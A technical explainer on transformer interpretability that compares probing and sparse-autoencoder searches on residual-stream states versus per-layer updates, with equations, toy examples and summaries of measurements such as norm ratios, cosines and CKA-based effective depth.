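# Residual updates and layer states: where to look for hidden features in a transformer

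## Background: what a transformer layer reads and what it writes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Between input and output, it keeps a vector for each token position, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers changes these vectors. For every change, part of a layer calculates a new vector and adds it to the existing one. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

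This view of the residual stream comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back, and the stream itself does no processing. Researchers can therefore study either the total at some depth or the separate vectors that were added to produce it.

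### The equations of one layer

The model first looks up the current token in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. That row becomes the starting vector, $h_0$. Older models such as GPT-2 also add a vector for the token's position. Most recent models instead add position information later, inside the attention calculation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026), so their $h_0$ depends on the token alone. The vector keeps the same width from the first layer to the last. That width is 2,880 in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

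Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Neither block takes the stream as it stands. Each works from a normalised copy, which most current models make with a formula called RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the width, $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling and adds a learned shift at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that have dropped both steps. Some form of rescaling is necessary because each layer adds more vectors to the stream, so the stream's length grows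 with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) makes this point from the same additive formula.

Write $h_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, counting layers from 0. In the notation of Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, one layer does this:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)) \qquad \text{(attention write)}$$
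$$\hat h_l = h_l + a_l \qquad \text{(mid state)}$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)) \qquad \text{(MLP write)}$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l \qquad \text{(next state)}$$

The order matters. The MLP's input already includes what the attention block of the same layer has just added. An *update* is any vector that a part of the model adds to the stream. A *component write* is the update of one component, so $a_l$ and $m_l$ are both component writes, and the total change over the layer is the *block delta*:

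$$\Delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l = a_l + m_l$$

Attention writes divide further. An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel (64 per layer in gpt-oss), and its output is the sum of theirs. For one head at position $t$ the write is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l^{(s)})$$

where $h_l^{(s)}$ is the state at position $s$. The weights $A_{t,s}$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the head calculates by comparing position $t$ with each position up to and including it. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which part of the source vector the head copies and in which direction it adds the copy. An attention write can therefore bring a position information that its own vector lacked.

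An MLP write cannot do that, since its only input is the mid state at the same position. In the standard form,

$$m_l = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 \mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l) + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times the stream's width. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the stream's width. Each neuron adds one fixed direction, its column of $W_2$, scaled by how active it is. Many current models use gated MLPs or replace the single MLP with a set of smaller "experts" and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In these models, the layer still adds one vector to the stream.

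Substituting the equations into one another, layer by layer, gives the sum on which everything later depends:

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} (a_k + m_k)$$

Any state is the embedding plus all earlier writes. Surveys often print this formula without the normalisation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do for simplicity in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The sum is still exact, because the normalisation applies only to the input of each block and not to the stream itself. The sum would not hold in a design that normalised the stream after every addition. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that in GPT-2-style models, a small error that enters at one layer carries through to the output by addition. Every later block also reads the altered stream and may change its own write, so the terms of the sum are not independent of one another.

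Addition also restricts how a model can revise what it has stored. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they found hints of heads and neurons that do so by adding the negative of what is there. A block can't overwrite a value directly. To turn a stored 3 into a 5, it has to output 2, so it must first work out the current value, as *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) notes in proposing a different kind of residual connection. What a block writes can therefore be a correction, whose size may differ from that of the resulting value.

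After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary token.

### Three layers in two dimensions

As a toy example, suppose the model has three layers, the stream has two coordinates, and the token's embedding is (4, 1). The writes below are invented, and the states are calculated from them.

| Layer | State entering | Attention write | Mid state | MLP write | State leaving | Block delta |
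|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $h_0$ = (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (5, 1) | (0, 2) | $h_1$ = (5, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 1 | $h_1$ = (5, 3) | (2, −1) | (7, 2) | (−1, 1) | $h_2$ = (6, 3) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | $h_2$ = (6, 3) | (0, 1) | (6, 4) | (1, −4) | $h_3$ = (7, 0) | (1, −3) |

Adding the three block deltas to the embedding gives (4, 1) + (1, 2) + (1, 0) + (1, −3) = (7, 0), which is $h_3$.

The second coordinate is 0 in the final state, although it started at 1 and five of the six component writes changed it. Writes also cancel within layer 1, where the attention block subtracts 1 from this coordinate and the MLP adds 1, leaving a 0 in the block delta. A researcher with only $h_3$ cannot recover any of this, because infinitely many sequences of writes end at (7, 0). With $h_1$ and $h_2$, the researcher can recover $\Delta_1$ by subtraction, and adding the mid state makes it possible to recover both component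 writes.

The blocks, meanwhile, work from rescaled copies. With $\gamma$ set to 1, the attention block of layer 0 receives (1.37, 0.34) and that of layer 2 receives (1.26, 0.63). The first coordinate grew from 4 to 6 in the stream and shrank in the copy, since the copy shows each coordinate relative to the length of the whole vector. (LayerNorm would be useless here. After it subtracts the mean, every two-coordinate vector comes out as roughly (1, −1), (−1, 1) or zero.)

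### Features, probes and dictionaries

Researchers search a real model for features rather than raw coordinates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate, for example, to mean anything.

A **feature** is a variable that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", usually modelled as a direction in the vector space with a strength that varies by input. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues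 add the causal condition that changing a feature's strength should change the related behaviour. They also review counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a single direction, so modelling features as directions is best seen as an approximation that often works.

A **hidden feature** is one that the model computes but that is not evident from its output or from a standard reading of its states. Some features can be read from the states even though the output does not reveal them. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes language models that encode which of two things causes the other but fail to express it in their yes/no answers. A simple classifier trained on the states detects the causal direction. A feature that such a classifier also missed would be hidden in a stronger sense.

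To train a **linear probe**, a researcher runs labelled inputs through a frozen model, records an internal vector $z$ for each, and fits a linear classifier such as $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$ to predict the label from $z$. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), when the probe succeeds, the variable is probably present in an easily accessible, often roughly linear, form. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the variable, and the information may still be present when a probe fails.

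**Superposition** means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes little error when few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. If the directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart, a pure red of strength 1 also measures −0.5 along green and along blue. These unwanted readings are called interference. A ReLU would remove them here because both are negative, but a purely linear readout would not. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the extreme case of two sparse features in one dimension. A ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition has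 been observed in small trained networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise in other ways too.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a tool for finding features without labels, on the assumption that superposition holds. It is a wide one-layer network that converts a vector $h$ into a long list of mostly zero activations $z$, its latents, and rebuilds $h$ from them:

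$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$
$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the hope is that the directions correspond to features. The full set of directions is a dictionary. Nothing in the loss requires $h$ to be a state: an attention write or an MLP write would do equally well. (A related tool, the transcoder, takes an MLP's input and predicts its output.)

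### The sum or the additions

A search for hidden features must therefore choose which vectors to give the probe or the dictionary. Most published work uses the sum, which is the residual stream state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call this state the most common target for probing. SAEs are usually trained on the residual stream, MLP outputs or attention outputs. Barez and colleagues describe the stream in the middle layers as the most studied setting and attention outputs as the least studied of the three sites. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) is typical in using only SAEs trained on the stream, including one with 65,536 latents for the 4,096-wide state at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It justifies this choice by describing the stream as the main path for information in the model.

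A layer can pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, so a feature that never appears there in any form cannot affect them. But a state combines the contributions of every layer so far, and the latest contribution can be a small part of it. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that the average block delta was 0.54 times as long as the state in a 12-layer model and only 0.18 times as long in a 64-layer one.

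There is less work on the additions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a probe on $\Delta_l$ to recognise the abstract pattern behind a sequence of words, such as ABBA for "cat dog dog cat". *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers both the stream and the additions for the Qwen3 models, with some SAEs on the stream after each layer and others on the output of the attention block.

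Whether such work can find features that appear *only* in updates depends on what "only" means. An MLP write is a fixed function of the mid state, so it cannot contain information that the mid state lacks. But it can put that information in a form that a linear readout can recover, even when the same readout fails on the mid state. Researchers call this property linear accessibility. Comparisons between updates and states should therefore measure linear accessibility, and they must specify whether the state is the one before the write, the one after it, or one many layers later.

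These are all differences between layers of one model, whereas Jacob and Santiago trained their "diff-SAEs" on differences between two models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at the same layer.

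## Recording updates and measuring their size and direction

Within one model, an update can be any of five kinds of vector, which differ in how much they sum before a researcher sees the result.

| Object | Formula | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Head write | $\sum_s A_{t,s} W_O W_V \mathrm{Norm}(h_l^{(s)})$ | Content that one head copies from many positions |
| Attention write | $a_l$ | All heads in the layer |
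| MLP write | $m_l$ | All active neurons (or experts) in the layer |
| Block delta | $h_{l+1} - h_l$ | The attention write and the MLP write |
| Delta over several layers | $h_j - h_i$ | Every write in layers $i$ to $j-1$ |

Recording a single head's write takes an extra step because most implementations join the outputs of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix, which produces only the sum of the heads' writes. To isolate one head, a researcher sets the other heads' entries to zero before the multiplication. The researcher can store just the head's output from before the multiplication and compute the write from it later. In Llama 3.1 8B, that output has 128 numbers, while the write has 4,096.

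In the coarser objects, opposite changes can cancel. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors of one prompt's tokens spread out, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. At the layer where effective rank was lowest, attention writes raised it by 5.4% on average and MLP writes lowered it by 6.6%. The two changes had opposite signs in both models on all three datasets. The net change across the layer would be less than 2%, so a researcher with only the block delta might conclude that the layer did very little.

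A delta over several layers makes sense when those layers build a feature together. But a 32-layer model has 528 runs of consecutive layers, so a researcher needs some idea of where to start and stop. Storage is also a constraint, since keeping both component writes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 520 GB per million tokens in 16-bit precision.

### Checks and exceptions

At every layer, the two component writes should add up to the difference between the states, and the embedding plus all the writes should equal the last state before the final normalisation. Any error should be tiny in 32-bit arithmetic, but it may not be in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for loading these models. Near 300, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding 0.9 to a coordinate of 300 leaves it at 300. The component write then includes the 0.9, but the difference between the states does not.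 The sums also often fail to match at the last layer because, for Llama and many other models, the list of hidden states that Hugging Face's transformers library returns ends with a vector that has already gone through the final normalisation.

If the sums are off by more than rounding, the model probably departs from the standard layer. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's open-weight models, normalise the output of each block before adding it to the stream:

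$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{post}}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))\big)$$

Here the write is the vector after the second normalisation. The vector before it has a different length, and usually a different direction because $\gamma$ rescales each coordinate separately. OLMo 2 also normalises the outputs of its blocks, but not their inputs. A researcher can still split such an attention write among heads. RMSNorm divides by a single number that depends on all the heads together, so the researcher can record that number and apply the same division and the same $\gamma$ to each head's part. The parts then add up to the write.

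The Pythia models, which the non-profit EleutherAI trained for research, run attention and the MLP in parallel:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}_1(h_l)) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}_2(h_l))$$

In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer both take $h_l$ as input, so there is no mid state, and the MLP write cannot depend on that layer's attention write. A researcher can still compute $h_l + a_l$, but no part of the model uses the result. Pythia passes the sum check, so the check does not reveal this problem. This affects half of Eliasof's measurements, because the state "after attention" in Pythia-2.8B can only be $h_l + a_l$.

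*Deep Delta Learning*, the experimental design that replaces plain addition, needs a new definition of the update altogether. In its simplest version the rule is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \beta_l\,(v_l - k_l^\top x_l)\,k_l$$

where $k_l$ is the block's output rescaled to length 1. Two small extra branches compute a target $v_l$ between 0 and 4 and a gate $\beta_l$ between 0 and 2. Suppose the state is (6, 3), the block outputs (0, 5), the target is 1 and the gate is 1. The direction is then (0, 1), the state currently reads 3 along it, and the model adds (0, −2). A researcher who recorded the block's output would see an increase of 5 where the model made a decrease of 2. The safe definition is the actual difference between successive states. In the larger variants the state is a matrix with four columns, so this difference is a matrix too, and the blocks read only a compressed, single-vector version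 of the state.

### Length and direction

Two numbers give a first description of an update. The norm ratio $r_l$ is its length relative to the state, and the cosine $c_l$ measures how far it points along the state or against it:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}, \qquad c_l = \frac{\Delta_l \cdot h_l}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert\,\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

For an MLP write, the comparison should be with the mid state (where there is one), since that is the vector it joins. Together the two numbers determine how similar the states before and after the update are:

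$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + r_l c_l}{\sqrt{1 + 2 r_l c_l + r_l^2}}$$

An update 0.18 times as long as the state and at right angles to it leaves the two states with a cosine of 0.98.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) suggest how to interpret the cosine if features are orthogonal. A value near zero means that the layer writes new features, a negative value means that it erases existing ones, and a positive value means that it strengthens them. They note two weaknesses in this interpretation. Features in superposition are not orthogonal, and the cosine does not reveal new features that a layer writes while also erasing or strengthening old ones.

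The cosine between an update and the state can hide an erasure, as in layer 2 of the toy model. The block adds a delta of (1, −3) to the state (6, 3), which removes the second coordinate completely. The norm ratio is 0.47, but the cosine is only −0.14, because the small addition to the large first coordinate offsets most of the erasure in the dot product. Averaging over thousands of tokens can hide more, since a mean cosine near zero can come from erasing on some tokens and strengthening on others.

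Csordás and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from the school mathematics set GSM8K. The norm ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch after it, and then largely negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it switched abruptly to positive, at about the depth where the norm ratio fell. The researchers interpret this as the model switching from erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it.

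Normalisation and weight decay can explain part of the fall in the norm ratio. At initialisation, every block's output has the same expected length because its input is normalised, while the residual stream keeps growing. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights. A small update can still be important. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers, skipping a late layer affected the model's current prediction about as much as skipping an early one, although it changed the updates from subsequent layers little.

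Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, repeated both measurements on block deltas in the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read short family stories and had to name the relation between two people, which took between 2 and 10 steps of inference. In most pretrained models, updates generally became shorter relative to the state in later layers. They were nearly orthogonal to the state in the middle layers, then became increasingly similar to it in direction. In Phi-1, the cosine appeared to follow the opposite trend.

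In pretrained models, there is only weak evidence that harder stories produce longer or more novel updates. Stories with more steps had slightly longer updates in some middle and late layers when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token, where the model has to produce the answer. The cosine tended to be closer to zero for easier stories, the opposite of what one would expect if harder stories produced more novel updates, though GPT-2 and Pythia sometimes showed the reverse. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on the task, almost all of these models had a markedly lower cosine for stories with more steps. Curth and colleagues interpret this as more new computation for harder problems. They also consider such similarity measures harder to interpret than direct readouts and interventions, and the toy example above gives one reason.

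### Why neighbouring states look alike

Suppose a model starts from zero and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. No two updates have anything in common. After $n$ updates the state has length $\sqrt{n}$, and its dot product with the next state is $n$, so

$$\cos(h_n, h_{n+1}) = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n+1}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

If a layer's state is the sum of mutually orthogonal updates of equal length, the states after 20 and 21 updates have a cosine of $\sqrt{20/21}$, or about 0.976. They look almost identical even though the 21st update is unrelated to the other twenty. That update accounts for 1/21 of the new state's squared length and has a cosine of 0.22 with that state, so older content can easily mask it. Even the states after 10 and 20 updates have a cosine of 0.71.

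High similarity between states is therefore no evidence that a layer did nothing. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* turns this observation into a measure. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of inputs is arranged at one layer with how the same inputs are arranged at another. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Write $C_{ij}$ for the CKA between the states of layers $i$ and $j$. The effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is then 1 divided by the average of $C_{ij}$ over all $L^2$ combinations of $i$ and $j$, including each layer with itself:

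$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

The effective depth is $L$ when the states at different layers are unrelated and 1 when they are all the same. For equal-sized, mutually uncorrelated updates, the CKA between states $i$ and $j$, with $i \le j$, is $i/j$ (0.952 for states 20 and 21, slightly below the cosine), and the effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$. With two layers, the four CKA values are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the effective depth is $2^2/3 = 4/3$. Under these assumptions it stays below 2 for any number of layers, so an effective depth of 1.5 in a 32-layer model doesn't mean that 30 layers are idle.

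The study applied the measure to sixteen models: five Pythia, three OLMo 2 and five Qwen3.5 models, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model read 10,000 passages of web text. Fifteen models scored 20% to 44% below the reference, and Gemma 3 12B scored 18% above it. Architecture accounts for much of the result, since models with random weights scored in the same low range as trained ones.

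Real states are even more alike than they would be if updates were orthogonal. Differences in update size do not explain this, because all sixteen models had a lower effective depth than a reference that used the measured sizes. Correlation between updates is more than enough to account for the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, a reference that also includes the measured correlation gives an effective depth of about 1.06, compared with a measured value of 1.48 and 1.94 from the simple reference. However, this calculation uses averages, which miss some of the variety in real states.

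An appendix gives figures for the updates themselves in six of the models. In the table below, the column for orthogonal updates comes from the $i/j$ formula, and the other figures are measurements.

| Model | Layers | CKA of adjacent states, orthogonal updates | CKA of adjacent states, measured | CKA of adjacent updates, measured | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
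| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Most of the similarity between neighbouring states would remain even if the updates were unrelated. Updates from neighbouring layers are less alike than the states, but a researcher who switches from states to updates will still find much of the same content at successive layers.

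The norm ratio is lowest in the deepest model, but six models from four families are not enough to separate the effect of depth from that of family or size. These ratios use the norm of the state after the update as the denominator, whereas Csordás and colleagues use the norm of the state before it. If the update is orthogonal to the state before it, converting to their definition changes 0.54 to 0.64 and leaves 0.18 almost unchanged, so the two sets of ratios are not directly comparable for shallow models.

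The averaging matters more for a feature search, because each vector in this study is the mean over all tokens of a passage. A feature that is active on one word in 500 hardly affects that mean, while the passage's topic affects it strongly. The correlation between updates may therefore be lower for individual tokens. CKA also has a sampling bias. In the study's control, unrelated random vectors with 1,024 dimensions scored 0.093 instead of 0. The bias grows with width and would reach about 0.34 for random vectors as wide as those of Qwen3.5-27B. It should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions.

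### Norm spikes at position 0

The vector at the first position of a text is often much longer than usual. Its length peaks at 310 times the usual length in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 2, and at 203 times in Mistral 7B. The peak ratio is 10 to 42 in the Pythia models, 11 in Gemma 3 12B, 3 to 6 in Qwen3.5 and below 3 in OLMo 2. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the first token. Llama's tokenizer always puts the same marker there, so the vector is identical for every text and carries no information about the text.

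A spike of this size can make an average misleading. In a 512-token passage, one vector 310 times as long as the others contributes as much to the mean as 310 ordinary vectors that all point the same way. The spike also distorts both diagnostics, because the layer that creates it has a very large norm ratio at that position and a layer that removes most of it has a cosine close to −1.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares several ways of dealing with spikes. One uses only position 1, the token after the first. Another divides each token's vector by its own length before averaging. The others remove the strongest one or three directions of variation across passages. With each method, Gemma 3 12B moved from 17% above the reference to between 27% and 42% below it, so its exceptional score was largely an artefact of averaging. Llama 3.1 8B moved from 24% below to between 35% and 41%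 below. However, the controls have side effects. Using only position 1 moved Qwen3.5-9B, which has a small spike, from 41% below the reference to 16% below.

(The same experiments show how much Gemma's second normalisation contributes. When the researchers removed it from trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the effective depth of all three fell almost to 1. The vector before that normalisation is thus a poor substitute for the write.)

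In a search for features, the simplest remedy is to leave position 0 and any padding tokens out of both the averages and the training data, then plot vector lengths by position to check for other spikes. This discards no real text with Llama, whose tokenizer adds a marker at the start, but it discards one real token per text if the tokenizer adds no marker. Dividing every update by its length is riskier, because the length may reflect the feature's strength. Removing the strongest directions could delete a feature.

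### Separating what the token's own vector predicts

A large part of an update may be routine, in the sense that the layer does much the same to all similar vectors. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, tries to subtract this part. For a state $h_l$ at one token, the method finds the 64 most similar states at the same layer, taken from other tokens. It then fits a linear map $T$ of limited rank that takes those states to their successors in the next layer, and applies $T$ to the original state. The block delta splits into two terms:

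$$\Delta_l = \underbrace{T(h_l) - h_l}_{\text{tokenwise part}} + \underbrace{h_{l+1} - T(h_l)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The tokenwise part uses no information from other positions in the text. Yoo applied the method to DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models, which are sequence models without attention. The full update pointed in almost the same direction as the tokenwise part. The remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the tokenwise part.

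To test whether the remainder affects the model's output, Yoo replaced the next state with $T(h_l)$, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The rank correlation between the size of the remainder and the size of this change averaged 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in the two Mamba models, and 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because replacing the state with $T(h_l)$ introduces an error exactly as large as the remainder, and larger errors of almost any kind would tend to change the output more. Comparing the remainder with random errors of the same length would show whether its direction has any special importance. The correlation also depends on how well the linear map fits. It was 0.80 where the fit was good and 0.06 where the fit was worst, even though the remainder is largest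 there and should be most interesting. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised the 0.06 to 0.53.

With 64 nearest neighbours and a rank of up to 64, the map can reproduce the successors of all its neighbours exactly, since even the narrowest of these models has 512 dimensions. Its accuracy on a new token then depends heavily on how close the neighbours are. A rare word whose neighbours are far away can have a large remainder even if the layer processed it in an ordinary way.

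The remainder also differs from what attention brought in. Mamba has no attention and shows a similar split. The remainder includes MLP effects on a token that are too nonlinear for the map to capture, and it excludes the part of an attention write that is predictable from the token's own vector, which goes into the tokenwise part. Yoo therefore treats the remainder as relative to the chosen type of map, and a more flexible map would leave less of it. The same is true of any regression residual that a researcher uses in place of an update, including as training data for a sparse dictionary.

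## What a state can hide and what an update can hide

Saying that a feature is visible "only in the update" can mean several things. The strongest is that the update contains information that the state lacks. A weaker one is that both vectors contain the information, but a linear readout recovers it only from the update. The weakest is that a linear readout works on both, but a search without labels misses the feature in the state because it accounts for so little of the state's variation. The choice of state also matters. A feature that an MLP writes at layer 12 may be unreadable just before the write, easy to read in $h_{13}$ and gone by $h_{20}$.

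### New information and new form

Since the mid state determines the MLP write, the write can only make existing information easier to read. Take the XOR of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the first two coordinates of the mid state are bits $x$ and $y$, with all four combinations equally likely. A linear classifier divides the plane with one straight line, and no line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it gets at most three of the four right. Leaving normalisation aside, two ReLU neurons compute the answer exactly:

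$$x \oplus y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

If the MLP writes this value to an empty third coordinate, the same linear probe can read it perfectly from both the MLP's update and the next state, $h_{l+1}$. The feature is therefore "only in the update" when compared with the mid state, but not when compared with the next state.

If the MLP adds the value to the first coordinate instead, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) both end up as (1, 1), although their XORs differ. No probe can then tell them apart in $h_{l+1}$. So an update can contain information that was in the state before it but is missing from the state after it. Exact collisions should be rare in a stream with thousands of coordinates, but two inputs that end up close together are almost as hard to separate once there is noise.

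An attention write can add information to a position's vector, because heads copy from other positions. Suppose the fourth word of a prompt names a city and a head copies the name to the tenth position, where the vector did not already contain it. The states at all positions up to the tenth, taken together, already contained the name, since they jointly determine the write.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) shows that information can survive after linear probes can no longer read it. The researchers used LEACE to erase the residual-stream direction that predicts a galaxy's spatial extent. After this erasure, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the training data. But one attention block later, a new linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in the label, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The block had rebuilt a linear representation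 from information that the erasure left behind, either in nonlinear form or spread across positions. A failed linear probe on a state is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, searched for new features at an MLP without labels. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that rebuilds several vectors from one shared set of latents. This one read only the stream before the MLP and had to rebuild both that vector and the MLP's write. Its latents fell into three clear groups, with directions mainly in the stream before the MLP, mainly in the write, or in both. The researchers call the latents found mainly in the write "newly computed". One of these was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for particular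 words of that kind.

These preliminary results support a narrower claim than "newly computed" suggests. Each latent is a linear function of the stream before the MLP, followed by a ReLU, so a linear readout with a threshold can recover its activity before the MLP runs. A single latent of this form could not represent XOR, although two together could, with one for each way the bits can differ. In the example, the MLP adds a separate direction for the general concept. That matters for dictionary learning, which searches for directions, but much less for probing.

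### Two states contain every block delta

A linear probe on a block delta multiplies $\Delta_l$ by a weight vector $w$. Since the delta is a difference, a probe that reads both boundary states can do the same:

$$w^\top \Delta_l = w^\top h_{l+1} + (-w)^\top h_l$$

A probe on the two concatenated states can therefore find any linear feature of a block delta, even one that a probe on either state alone would miss. The argument extends to component writes only if the researcher also has the mid state.

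In practice, a probe on the delta may do better than the joint probe when there are few labeled examples, because it has the subtraction built in. The joint probe has twice as many weights and has to learn that the second half should be the negative of the first. The delta probe's advantage should shrink as the number of examples grows.

### Masking

Suppose a layer writes a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 equally often, along a direction $w$ of length 1. The write also has noise $n$ with variance 0.25. The state already varies along $w$ because of older content $c$, which has variance 9 and is unrelated to the label. Assume that the noise and the old content both have a mean of zero and a normal distribution. Then

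$$w^\top h_l = c, \qquad w^\top \Delta_l = y + n, \qquad w^\top h_{l+1} = c + y + n$$

The best guess of the label from one reading is the reading's sign. In the update, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the label lies two standard deviations from zero and the guess is right 98% of the time. In the next state, the noise and the old content together have a variance of 9.25, or a standard deviation of 3.04, so the label lies a third of a standard deviation from zero and the guess is right 63% of the time.

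A state probe can use other directions too. Suppose a second direction $u$ also carries the old content, with its own noise of variance 0.25. The probe can subtract 0.97 (9/9.25) times the reading along $u$ from the reading along $w$. This removes most of the old content and leaves a variance of 0.24. Adding the 0.25 from the write gives a total variance of 0.49 and an accuracy of 92%.

| What the probe reads | Variance unrelated to the label | Accuracy |
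|---|---|---|
| The update along $w$ | 0.25 | 98% |
| The next state along $w$ | 9.25 | 63% |
| The next state along $w$ and $u$ | 0.49 | 92% |
| Both boundary states along $w$ | 0.25 | 98% |

Masking is severe here only when the stream has no second copy of the old content for the probe to subtract. Real states have thousands of directions, so a trained probe will often find a partial copy, and the gap between updates and states should usually be smaller than the one calculated along a single direction. Masking should also be weaker for features that later blocks use. Those blocks read the same crowded state and must separate the label from older content, so training should favour a direction in which the label is easy to read. Still, the relative sizes in the example are realistic. Along $w$, the update is about 0.35 times as long as the next state, which is within the range of ratios that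 *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* measured for whole updates.

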